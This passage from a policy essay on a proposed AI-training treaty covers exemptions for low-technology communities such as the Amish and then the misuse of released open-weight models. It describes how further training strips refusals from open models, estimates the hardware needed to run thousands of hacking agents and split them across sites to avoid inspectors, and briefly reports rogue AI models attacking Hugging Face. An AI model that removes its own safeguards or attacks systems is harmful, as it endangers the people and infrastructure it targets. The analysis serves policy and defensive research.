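A government could also protect the settlement by placing duties on everyone and then exempting the Amish. American law has long included such exemptions, and officials and judges have had to decide many questions about the people who request them.

Social Security taxes American workers to pay for pensions and other benefits. The Amish believe they have a religious duty to care for their own elderly and needy, and many object to both the tax and the benefits. Congress therefore created an exemption for self-employed objectors. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Lee* (1982), an applicant must belong to a recognized religious sect, follow its established teachings, be conscientiously opposed to insurance, and give up all Social Security benefits. The government must also find that the sect provides sufficiently for its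 dependent members. The statute also requires the sect to have existed continuously since 1950.

These conditions exclude people whose objections are just as sincere. The Court mentions a follower of the Indian guru Sai Baba who opposed insurance on religious grounds but did not get the exemption, because his faith did not provide for its dependent members.

Lee, an Amish farmer and carpenter in Pennsylvania, employed other Amish men from 1970 to 1977 without paying Social Security tax. The Internal Revenue Service said he owed more than $27,000. He paid $91 and sued for a refund. The Supreme Court accepted that the tax conflicted with his faith, but all nine justices ruled against him. Congress had exempted only self-employed members of sects like the Amish, and the Court would not extend the exemption to employers. It reasoned that if it did, people who believed war was a sin could refuse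 to pay the part of their income tax that funds the military. It added that a man who chooses to go into business cannot be excused by his faith from laws that bind everyone else in that business. In 1988, Congress extended the exemption to employers and employees who both belong to such sects.

Ten years before Lee lost, Amish parents won *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) in the U.S. Supreme Court. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16, but these parents kept theirs at home after eighth grade and taught them practical skills for rural life. A county court fined them $5 each. The Supreme Court decided that their religious freedom outweighed the state's interest in further schooling, as the National Constitution Center explains. The Court relied heavily on the long history of the Amish as a separate religious community, and said that someone who rejected modern values for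 personal reasons, as Thoreau did at Walden Pond, would have no such claim. A town that refused AI for secular reasons would probably lose a similar case.

Under a rule about chips, officials only have to count hardware. They don't need to know whether a town refuses AI because of scripture, worries about jobs or dislike. A new community is treated the same as one three centuries old. People can join or leave without telling the government, and a teenager who buys a phone doesn't put her neighbors' legal status at risk. Nobody has to certify who belongs, so church leaders don't gain power by doing it.

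But a rule about chips doesn't help someone who owns enough of them to be covered and objects to registering. The furniture factory's owner would need an exemption, and the ruling against Lee suggests he would have trouble getting one. Justice Stevens, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, pointed out that excusing more Amish would probably save Social Security money, because they would give up benefits worth more than their taxes. Exempting a cluster from monitoring would bring no such saving, and if one cluster could help cause a catastrophe, a court would have more reason to refuse than it had in Lee's case. The protection therefore depends almost entirely on setting the limit above what abstaining communities own.

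### When the object is a cow

Livestock identification shows how a rule about objects can hurt an abstaining community that owns them. In 2005 the US Department of Agriculture published plans for a national system to number farms and animals so that officials could trace disease outbreaks. The reasoning resembles the case for a universal AI ban, since an infection on one farm can spread to neighbors who took every precaution. The plans were not aimed at the Amish, but they affected them because many Amish families keep cattle.

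The program was voluntary for states. Michigan adopted it and required property registration and cattle identification as part of its campaign against bovine tuberculosis, according to Hobby Farms. Marquette Law School's *And He Causeth All, Both Small and Great* explains that some Christians connect such numbering with the "mark" the Book of Revelation warns about. The farmers who sued also feared that an agreement between the federal and state agencies would require officials to stop and inspect livestock vehicles without a warrant.

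Religion Clause's *Religious Objections To USDA's Animal Tagging Program Rejected* (2009) reports that the religious objectors lost in federal court that July. The judge treated the tagging requirement as Michigan's, so the lawsuit had challenged the wrong program by suing over the federal one. The judge also noted that Amish cattle already wore numbered metal ear tags (The Register, 2009).

Wisconsin passed a law in 2005 requiring every farm with livestock to register. Emanuel Miller Jr., a 28-year-old Amish pig farmer from the town of Loyal, refused, and the district attorney took him to court. According to Peaceful Societies, a website about communities that avoid violence, he objected to the number the state would assign to his farm, so collecting less information about his pigs would not have satisfied him.

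The dispute over tags continued long after the original program. In 2024 the Department of Agriculture required official ear tags for cattle and bison to be readable electronically as well as by eye. Ranchers sued in *RCALF v. USDA* (2024), alleging that the department had pursued electronic tracking through several failed attempts without rationally weighing the costs and benefits.

An Amish farm can do without AI chips much more easily than without cattle, so a chip rule should cause far fewer conflicts. But a law that required every landowner to file a form stating that they owned no AI chips would repeat Miller's dispute on farms that have no connection with AI. The treaty's register avoids this by listing only clusters above the limit. National lawmakers would have to avoid requiring a form from everyone else.

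### What nuclear inspectors learned about leaving small holders alone

An authority that asks nothing of a place may not notice when the place acquires something dangerous. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, made this mistake with its small quantities protocol.

Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty agree to account for their nuclear material and admit inspectors. For a country with almost no such material, the full procedures would be a lot of work for little benefit. In 1971 the IAEA developed the small quantities protocol, which suspended most of them while the country stayed below set limits, such as ten metric tons of natural uranium, and had no nuclear material in a facility. Any country could qualify, whatever its government or beliefs. By 2005 the protocol was in force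 in 76 countries, according to the IAEA.

The original text allowed these countries to hold small amounts of nuclear material without reporting them and suspended the IAEA's right to inspect, so the agency had little means of checking that a country still qualified. In early 2005 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, called the protocol "a remaining weakness in the safeguards system." According to the Arms Control Association, the IAEA's board took up the problem at a meeting that opened on June 13, and Saudi Arabia signed its own protocol three days later. The agency was then investigating Saudi Arabia, among other countries, as a possible customer of Pakistani official Abdul Qadeer Khan's nuclear smuggling network.

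In September the board kept the protocol but tightened it. A country that has or plans a nuclear facility no longer qualifies for it, according to the IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006). Countries that do qualify must send an initial report on their nuclear material, give notice as soon as they decide to build a facility, and allow inspections. They can combine most of their routine reporting into one annual report.

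Changing the existing protocols took much longer, because each country had to agree to amend its own. By the end of June 2006, seven countries had accepted the changes. The IAEA was still working on the old protocols in 2015. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2015* (IAEA, 2016) records one amendment and three cancellations that year.

An AI treaty should therefore include the right to inspect from the beginning, even for places where inspectors never expect to use it. The draft treaty does so through challenge inspections. The treaty can require less of a settlement than the revised protocol requires of a small country, because AI chips come from a few factories whose records show where they went, while a country may have uranium in its own ground. As long as those records are good, the settlement doesn't have to report anything.

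### Whether lightly watched places become hiding places

A smuggler might still try to hide a cluster among the Amish because he expects nobody to look there. For 16 chips, he would need about $500,000 worth of hardware, someone to maintain it, a way to cool it and 24 kilowatts of continuous power, or 576 kilowatt-hours a day. A diesel generator that burns 0.3 liters per kilowatt-hour would use about 170 liters a day. Solar power would require roughly 350 panels, plus batteries for the night.

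The neighbors would hear the generator or see the panels, and the fuel supplier would probably notice an unusual new customer. A larger cluster would be harder to explain, because at the same rates 1,000 chips would need a 30,000-liter tanker of diesel about every three days, and 10,000 chips would need three or four tankers a day. A rented city workshop with grid power and noisy neighbors would be a much better hiding place.

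A village with grid electricity and a cold store would suit the smuggler better than an off-grid settlement. His 24 kilowatts would not stand out in the village, and people who have never seen a server might believe he was running freezers. A community that keeps its distance from the government might also be slow to report him. The treaty would protect anyone who reported him in good faith, along with their family, but the villagers would need to know this and be able to report by letter or in person.

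To find clusters too small to detect through satellite images or power data, Scher and colleagues propose mandatory reporting, offers to buy or store chips, sting operations and surveillance of the black market. Most of these measures target the chips and the people who trade in them, so a smuggler would gain little extra protection by moving chips to a remote village. The researchers still allow two years to register clusters this small and admit that finding them would be challenging. Some might stay hidden in the countryside, as others would in cities.

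The danger would be greater if abstaining communities were legally immune from inspection, because a smuggler would then have a good reason to rent an Amish barn. Under a rule that applied to hardware wherever it was, evidence strong enough to justify searching a city warehouse would also justify searching the barn. The settlement would be free of inspections because there was no evidence of a cluster there, and a smuggler who moved in would begin to create some.

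### What abstaining communities are still owed

A community with no duties under the draft treaty can still suffer from a mistake or a change in the rules, but the treaty gives communities and individuals no formal role in how either is handled. The United States and China can amend the treaty by agreeing with each other. Other member states may suggest amendments, which the two countries are free to ignore, and may attend a review conference every three years.

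If officials lowered the limit from 16 H100-equivalents to five, even a furniture workshop with 20 gaming cards would have to register. The treaty's thirty-day emergency procedure would allow that change overnight, which a real emergency might justify. Before making the change permanent, national authorities could hold hearings in the affected places and publish an estimate of how many more owners it would cover. Abstaining communities could also send observers to the review conferences.

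Low-technology communities have an even larger stake in the decision to end the ban. Scher and colleagues begin their proposal by citing a public statement against building superintelligence without "strong public buy-in," among other conditions. But their own list of possible conditions for lifting the restrictions includes progress in safety research and controls on misuse, not public consent. Aguirre wants such choices to follow a "meaningful global inclusive discussion." People who refuse AI belong in that discussion because they would live with the result even if they never used the technology.

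Low-technology communities also need notice in a form they can use. A government that announced new limits only on a website, or accepted replies only through one, would in effect require the Amish to use a computer to learn about the limits or respond to them. Letters and public meetings would avoid this at little cost. The notice should state plainly that people without AI hardware have nothing to file.

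A mistaken inspection would be rare but frightening. Under the treaty, the host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. At an Amish settlement, foreign officials could stop every buggy on the way to church. The treaty limits these inspections to 20 a year in each country, but it does not limit searches by the country's own police. National law would have to specify when the police need a warrant.

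If the inspectors found nothing, the settlement could not complain under the treaty, because only states can raise a dispute. The treaty also requires inspectors to protect the inspected state's sensitive information, but it doesn't mention the household's. A national law could fill the gap by requiring a written statement to the family that the suspicion was wrong, deletion of any pictures and records inspectors made on the farm, and payment for damage and lost work. Even if all 20 inspections in a year were mistakes and the government paid $50,000 for each, the total would be $1 million, or the price of about 32 H100s.

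## What released models make possible without a data center

The draft treaty regulates chips and the training of new models. A model that is already public needs no more training, and anyone with the file can run it on equipment too small to require registration.

### Why nobody can recall a released model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model that people used through ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights that August. When the paper was written, people were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and OpenAI had no way to withdraw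 it.

Many of those downloads are probably repeats. But suppose a million separate copies exist, and governments persuade the owners of 99.9 percent of them to delete the file. A thousand copies would remain, and anyone who had one could make more.

Hugging Face could stop offering the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant barrier to casual users with bad intentions, though a determined one could still get a copy from somebody who had kept it. Even a very large model is easy to pass on. A 500-gigabyte file takes about 11 hours to download over a 100-megabit-per-second home connection and fits on a portable drive.

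The developer also can't see private use, because only the owner sees the questions sent to a model on a private server. Most owners have ordinary reasons for keeping a model private. A hospital, for example, may want to keep patients' records in the building, but outsiders can't tell its server from a criminal's.

Theft could put closed models in the same position. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centers may not withstand the most capable attackers. A ban on training would leave the best closed models on company servers, where somebody could still steal them.

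### How much equipment a released model needs

To run quickly, a model's parameters have to fit in the memory of the chips. The memory they take, in bytes, is:

number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

At 16 bits each, a trillion parameters take 2,000 GB. That would fill 25 chips with 80 GB of memory each, more than the treaty lets anyone keep unregistered. But users can round each parameter to 4 bits, usually with a modest loss of quality. The same model then takes:

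10¹² × 4 / 8 = 5 × 10¹¹ bytes, or 500 GB

Seven 80-GB chips can hold that, and a standard server has eight, half of what the 16-chip limit allows. At 1.5 kW per chip, the server would draw 12 kW, about as much as ten homes. Its chips would cost about $250,000 at 2025 prices.

A trillion parameters is a realistic size for an open model. The Chinese company Z.AI has already released one that large, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.AI helped to write. Many open models are much smaller:

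| Model | Memory at 4 bits | Chips that hold it | Power draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (20 billion parameters) | 10 GB | One gaming card | About 0.4 kW |
| gpt-oss-120b (120 billion) | 60 GB | One 80-GB chip | 1.5 kW |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B (235 billion) | 118 GB | Two 80-GB chips | 3 kW |
| A model with 1 trillion parameters | 500 GB | Seven 80-GB chips, in a server of eight | 12 kW |

These sizes cover only the parameters, and running a model takes some additional memory. A cluster limit low enough to cover the first row would also cover home computers.

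Training these models took far more equipment than running them does. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Eight H100s running at 40 percent of their peak would need about 40 years to do that much computation, but they could run the finished model as soon as it was downloaded.

Training R1 took about four times as much compute as the treaty would allow for a single run, and training gpt-oss-120b took about five times as much, or 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI gives similar estimates for other open models, including 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Z.AI's GLM-4.7 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Under the treaty, people could keep running all of these models on servers the regime doesn't monitor.

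### What a small cluster cannot do

An eight-chip server with 640 GB of memory can hold only one copy of a trillion-parameter model, whose parameters take up 500 GB. That copy can work on several tasks at once, but each task needs memory for the text the model has read and written so far. If each task takes 5 GB, the remaining 140 GB is enough to run 28 agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own).

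Some attacks might need thousands of agents, such as probing many companies' networks at once. At 28 agents per server, 3,000 agents would need 108 servers with 864 chips. The chips would cost about $27 million and draw 1.3 MW, as much as a hospital. That many chips is far above the cluster limit, and officials who compared sales records with owners' declarations should notice they were missing.

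The attacker could divide the chips among 54 sites, with 16 chips at each. This would be much easier than dividing a training run, because each server can work on its own tasks and needs only an ordinary internet connection. The sites would still count as one cluster, but inspectors would first have to discover that they were connected.

The attacker could also rent chips in a declared data center. The inspectors that Scher and colleagues propose would first check whether chips are training new models or running old ones, so the agents might pass as permitted use. The data center's operator would have a better chance of noticing, since it knows who is paying for the chips.

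Tse and colleagues argue that the cost of running and altering the largest open models concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers. Z.AI publishes such models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but hardware prices partly support it. An individual would struggle to find $250,000 for a server, though a criminal group or a small extremist organization might manage it.

How much an attacker gains from a larger cluster depends on the kind of harm. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that having gpt-oss answer the same biology questions many times and taking the most common answer didn't improve its scores. Somebody who wants advice about a pathogen would therefore gain little from a data center.

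Repeated attempts helped more with hacking. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75 percent of a set of professional-level challenges. A small server could make that many attempts, but more slowly than a data center. The researchers think needing so many attempts would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live network, but not one searching a private copy of a program for flaws.

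Synthetic images of child sexual abuse are already common, and Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making them. Such models can run on a home computer.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The danger from released models depends on how capable they are. Epoch AI combines dozens of tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 its researchers Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the lag at three months and 7 points.

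The true lag may be longer. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compared those tests with private ones whose questions developers had not seen. The results suggested that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post also notes that private tests might exaggerate the gap, because the outside companies that host open models for testers may run them badly.

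The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which models looked at photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and answered questions about the assembly. Open models were about seven months behind on this test.

A short lag in time can also go with a large gap in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index, on which the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model had already reached 60.

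Models that fit on a gaming card seem to be further behind, though the evidence is thin. Epoch AI's table scores Qwen 3.5 Flash at about 145. Alibaba runs Flash on its own servers and bases it on a model with 35 billion parameters, which would take 17.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter and so fit on a high-end gaming card. Qwen 3.5 Flash appeared in February 2026, ten months after OpenAI's closed model o3, which scored 147. This suggests a lag of at least ten months. But this is a single model, its score could be off by several points, and a version rounded to 4 bits might do worse.

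What people can still run in private after a ban depends on when the ban starts. If training had stopped everywhere in May 2026, the public would still have had models about as capable as the best closed models from four to eight months earlier. Each further month of open releases raises that level, and a later agreement can't lower it.

### Evidence on hacking

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two recent open models, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

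The institute tested models on specific hacking tasks and simulated computer networks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Its researchers warned that the shrinking gap between open and frontier models leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that in 2025 the best models began to complete tasks that normally require more than ten years of experience. If the measured lag holds for those tasks, open models could do some of them by 2026.

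The hardest tasks may be an exception. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The test measures how far a model gets toward turning each flaw into a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 but could not complete the most difficult stages, where the leading American models did much better. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping.

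Success in a test doesn't show that a model could shut down a real hospital or power grid, where staff may notice an intruder and respond. Defenders can also use the same models to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites an early poll of experts suggesting that attackers may benefit more, at least in the short term, because they need only one success while defenders have to protect everything. The tests make serious attacks with released models plausible, but they can't show how often such attacks would succeed.

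### Evidence on biological weapons

In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections on new closed models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists real-time monitoring and access controls among these protections. A developer can't impose either on people who have downloaded an open model.

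Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking.

The altered model was usually no better than o3. On OpenAI's biology tests, it scored one point above o3 for practical know-how and lower on everything else. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. In tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3. Further training hardly improved its hacking, and it failed every exercise on a simulated network unless it received hints.

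OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach High in biology or hacking. The company also found that another open model already scored as well as gpt-oss, or nearly as well, on most biology tests.

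This last comparison supports releasing one more model, but it is weak evidence about the total danger. Bengio's and Wallace's teams both point out that if each release is only slightly more capable than the last, every release can look acceptable while the risk keeps growing. OpenAI was also judging its own product, and it did not give rival open models the same extra training.

The results are also dated. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scores 141 and o3 scores 147, but Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 had reached 152 by April 2026. Although the index isn't a biology test, these scores are a reason not to assume that the best open models are still weaker than o3.

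Hardware limits would hinder an attacker trying to repeat OpenAI's experiment in full. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, $1 million buys 500,000 chip-hours, enough for about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is seven times the treaty's limit for further training of an old model, and 16 chips would take three and a half years to perform that much computation. The treaty's limits would not prevent an attacker from removing a model's refusals, which takes far less computation.

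Written tests also can't show whether a person could do the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the virus they tried to produce was harmless.

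The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) succeeded, a difference that chance easily explains.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. About 69 percent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 55 percent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers monitored. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. If 10 in 100 novices could do a task with the internet alone, about 14 could do it with AI, though the plausible range is 7 to 26.

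The range is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is therefore evidence against a very large effect on novices in 2025, but a moderate effect is still possible.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and the novices could not always tell. Newer models may make fewer errors, and a trained biologist would catch more of them and might gain more from AI. But the trial supplied an equipped laboratory, while a real attacker would have to find the space and buy the materials without attracting attention.

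All the models in the trial were closed, and the strongest was GPT-5, which participants had for the last two weeks. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 150 points, slightly fewer than the open model Kimi K2.6, so the trial roughly indicates how much open models of spring 2026 could help a novice. It is a poor guide to how much later open models could help an expert.

### How long safeguards last

Developers protect some models with separate programs that screen questions and answers, but anyone who runs an open model privately can leave these out. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo that. Wallace and colleagues got gpt-oss to comply with nearly every unsafe request without making it less capable. Casper and colleagues report that people have already published thousands of altered text models, so most criminals would not have to do this work themselves.

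Researchers are trying to make such changes harder. One method, unlearning, trains a finished model to lose dangerous knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues report in their 2025 update that a small amount of further training can bring the knowledge back.

Removing dangerous material from the training data works better, since it is hard to make a model recall what it never learned. In one project that Casper and colleagues describe, the filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says filtering can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defenses developers add later. Filtering may also leave the model without some useful abilities.

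OpenAI had less success. It cut several biology-related parts of gpt-oss's training data by about half, yet the model scored roughly as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filtering matter a lot. They think filtering works best when developers remove material from a whole scientific field. That would be hard for hacking, because programmers need much of the same knowledge to secure their software.

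Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make this too laborious for most attackers. That could still prevent many crimes. A group with $250,000 for a server but no machine-learning expert might give up if removing the safeguards took months of skilled work.

Filtering can only protect models that developers have yet to train, not the copies of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b that people already have. The treaty would keep new models smaller than these, so unless training methods improved a great deal, an attacker would usually be better off with an older, less protected model.

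### What remains of the argument for monitoring hardware

The argument for monitoring hardware is based on the claim that building dangerous new AI systems takes large amounts of specialized hardware. Released models don't contradict this. Eight chips can run DeepSeek-R1, but they would have needed 40 years to do the computation that went into training it. Tracking chips and data centers could still stop a company or government from training a much stronger successor, as long as training needs that much hardware.

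Running a released model takes one server at most, and sometimes only a gaming card, so misuse doesn't require a data center. Authorities can't reliably detect or count this hardware, because a 12-kilowatt server looks like a small shop's refrigeration to the power company and satellites can't see it. Sales records might reveal who bought the server's eight chips, but the treaty doesn't require the owner to register them, and a gaming card wouldn't appear in the records. Hardware monitoring can therefore enforce a ban on building dangerous AI and still not prevent people from misusing models that already exist. Large-scale misuse is a partial exception, because running thousands of agents takes hundreds of chips.

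The claim that a community without the hardware has no duties also still holds. An off-grid Amish settlement can't run a released model or train a new one, so these models give officials no new reason to inspect it. The village with ten gaming computers is different, because each of them could probably run gpt-oss-20b, as could millions of others in ordinary homes.

Whether governments will want to watch those homes depends on how much harm the models can do. The published evidence doesn't show that an open model lets a novice make a biological weapon. The evidence is much weaker on what trained biologists, the people most likely to succeed, could do with the models of late 2026. If a biologist caused an epidemic with help from a model on a home computer, the public would probably demand controls far beyond data centers.

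## Ways to limit misuse of released models, and whom each would watch

Governments can limit misuse without watching people in their homes. They can stop companies from releasing more models, make firms that rent out computing power check their customers, control the materials an attacker would need, and make attacks less harmful. Each measure affects ordinary life more than the one before it, though a low-technology community would hardly notice any except the last.

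### Ending new open releases

Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, nobody would hunt for existing copies. The rule would bind the large companies that can afford such training, and inspectors would already be in their data centers. An off-grid settlement or a village with ten gaming computers would not have to do anything.

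By 2030, though, people may already have downloaded much more dangerous models. In 2026 Scott Alexander expected open models to match Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The US government had temporarily banned Fable for fear that hackers and terrorists would use it, and Anthropic was keeping Mythos from the public. If the lag stays the same, a ban at the end of 2030 would leave the public with models equivalent to the best closed ones from mid-2030.

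Companies might stop releasing open models before a ban requires it, for their own reasons. Recent open models cost more than $100 million to train, and Alexander doubts that a developer who spent $10 billion on a model in 2030 would give it away. He still considers the ban a real loss of freedom, because a downloaded model is the only kind that its user truly controls. Plan A tries to make up for this by having companies publish their algorithms, so that others with enough chips could build comparable models. It projects that about ten companies in three to six countries will have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power by 2035. Alexander is less hopeful, because a government could adopt the ban without the duty to publish, or press foreign companies to block its citizens.

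Some researchers think the danger is already great enough to justify withholding models. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* that releasing models able to help make biological weapons would cause many deaths in expectation, because current defenses are weak. Better screening of DNA orders would reduce the expected deaths.

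Alexander would rather wait. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he predicts that smaller disasters will come first and that governments will then act quickly, as they did after September 11. He notes that most bioterrorists are bad at it, and that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero. He argues that AI would make such people twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so the warning might be an anthrax letter that killed two people instead of one. He admits that attacks are rare and AI moves fast, so there may be no smaller attack before a large one. Waiting also means that the model that made the first attack possible would still be in circulation after a ban passed.

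Much of the technology industry opposes a ban at any date. More than 200 companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, signed the letter published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They concede that open models carry "real and distinct risks" but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. Many signatories have money at stake because they sell chips, cloud services or software to people who run open models.

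One incident that month supports them. After rogue OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, but the model's safeguards could not identify it as the victim. Its head of machine learning told CNBC that the company turned to the open model GLM-5.2 and contained the attack "very quickly," according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. Developers of closed models could fix this problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted version, but a small hospital might wait a long time for verification.

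Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, makes a different case against restriction. Most countries can't train advanced models, and only 30 have public cloud services that offer AI chips. If governments restrict open models without providing a supervised alternative, he expects people to turn to unapproved tools, foreign clouds and suppliers outside Western rules, where authorities see less. He cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent of whom knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organizations had banned. He also points out that the safeguards of closed models can be broken too, as researchers did with an OpenAI model through the company's own retraining service for less than 20 cents.

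Gomes's evidence shows that people evade rules about tools they can still get. Under a ban on training new open models, there would be no newer ones to get unless a developer broke the ban. If the United States acted alone, Chinese developers would supply the models and Gomes would probably be right. If both countries enforced the ban, most people would be left with older open models or services that a company can monitor. His worry about dependence would still apply, since a hospital in a country without AI chips would have to send its records abroad or use an aging model.

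Gomes would put the safeguards into the chips, which would log large training runs and check in with an authority. He accepts that chips already in use would run for years without these features. Logs from data centers would also not cover a small model running on someone's gaming card.

Some proposals fall between a ban and free release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes sharing capable models under conditions and restricting them where misuse is a credible threat. Casper and colleagues recommend research on staged release, in which a developer gives limited access first and watches for trouble. After a stage, the developer can decide to keep the model closed.

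### Checking who rents computing power

A firm that rents out chips can check customers much as a bank does, by asking for identification, confirming the source of the payment and comparing the name with sanctions lists. It can also see how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Rules that the Trump administration adopted in January 2026 already require chipmakers, for certain sales, to prove that the buyers check their own customers.

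How much more the firm can see depends on what it sells. If it rents out bare chips, the customer loads the model and the firm normally doesn't read the questions people ask it. If the firm runs an open model itself and sells the answers, it can screen questions just as OpenAI or Anthropic can.

Checks on customers who rent bare chips would mainly catch large operations. A campaign with 3,000 hacking agents would need about 864 chips and, at $2 per chip-hour, cost more than $41,000 a day. A new company with a bill that size would stand out. But a single 80-gigabyte chip can run gpt-oss-120b, and renting one for an evening would cost about $10. To catch a customer that small, firms would have to identify every student and hobbyist who rents a chip. They would still miss anyone running a smaller model at home, so customer checks do little against a person seeking advice about a pathogen.

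Attackers could also rent AI chips in a country with looser rules. Few enough countries rent out these chips publicly that a common rule is possible, but it would not cover private or undeclared data centers.

Screening what people ask intrudes further on privacy, and the results are hard to act on. In February 2026, a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI had closed the shooter's account months earlier because of posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided that the posts did not show a credible or imminent plan. A lower threshold for reporting might have alerted the police, but it would also have sent them to question many novelists and angry teenagers.

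Plan A would make this kind of review harder because it calls for consumer AI services to keep no record of conversations. A service could still block a dangerous question as it arrived, but could not look back over six months of questions that each seemed harmless.

None of this involves people who don't rent chips or use chatbots. If a village clinic sends X-rays to a city hospital for analysis, the hospital is the cloud company's customer, so it would show the identification.

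### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who gets advice from a downloaded model on making a virus still has to obtain the physical ingredients. For a virus built from its genetic sequence, these include custom-made DNA. Biologists order it from specialized companies to develop vaccines, study diseases and improve crops.

A company that screens DNA orders runs each one through software that compares it with the genes of dangerous organisms. If the software finds a match, an employee asks who the customer is, where they work and what they need the material for. The company then fills the order, refuses it or tells the authorities. The check works equally well whether the buyer learned from an AI model, a textbook or a former colleague, and however many copies of the model exist.

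Screening began as voluntary, and at the end of 2026 it was still only partly compulsory under American law. A new federal policy covers scientists who receive government money. The title of NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* suggests that the policy leaves out buyers who use their own money. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, thinks the government's design is workable and wants Congress to extend it to everyone.

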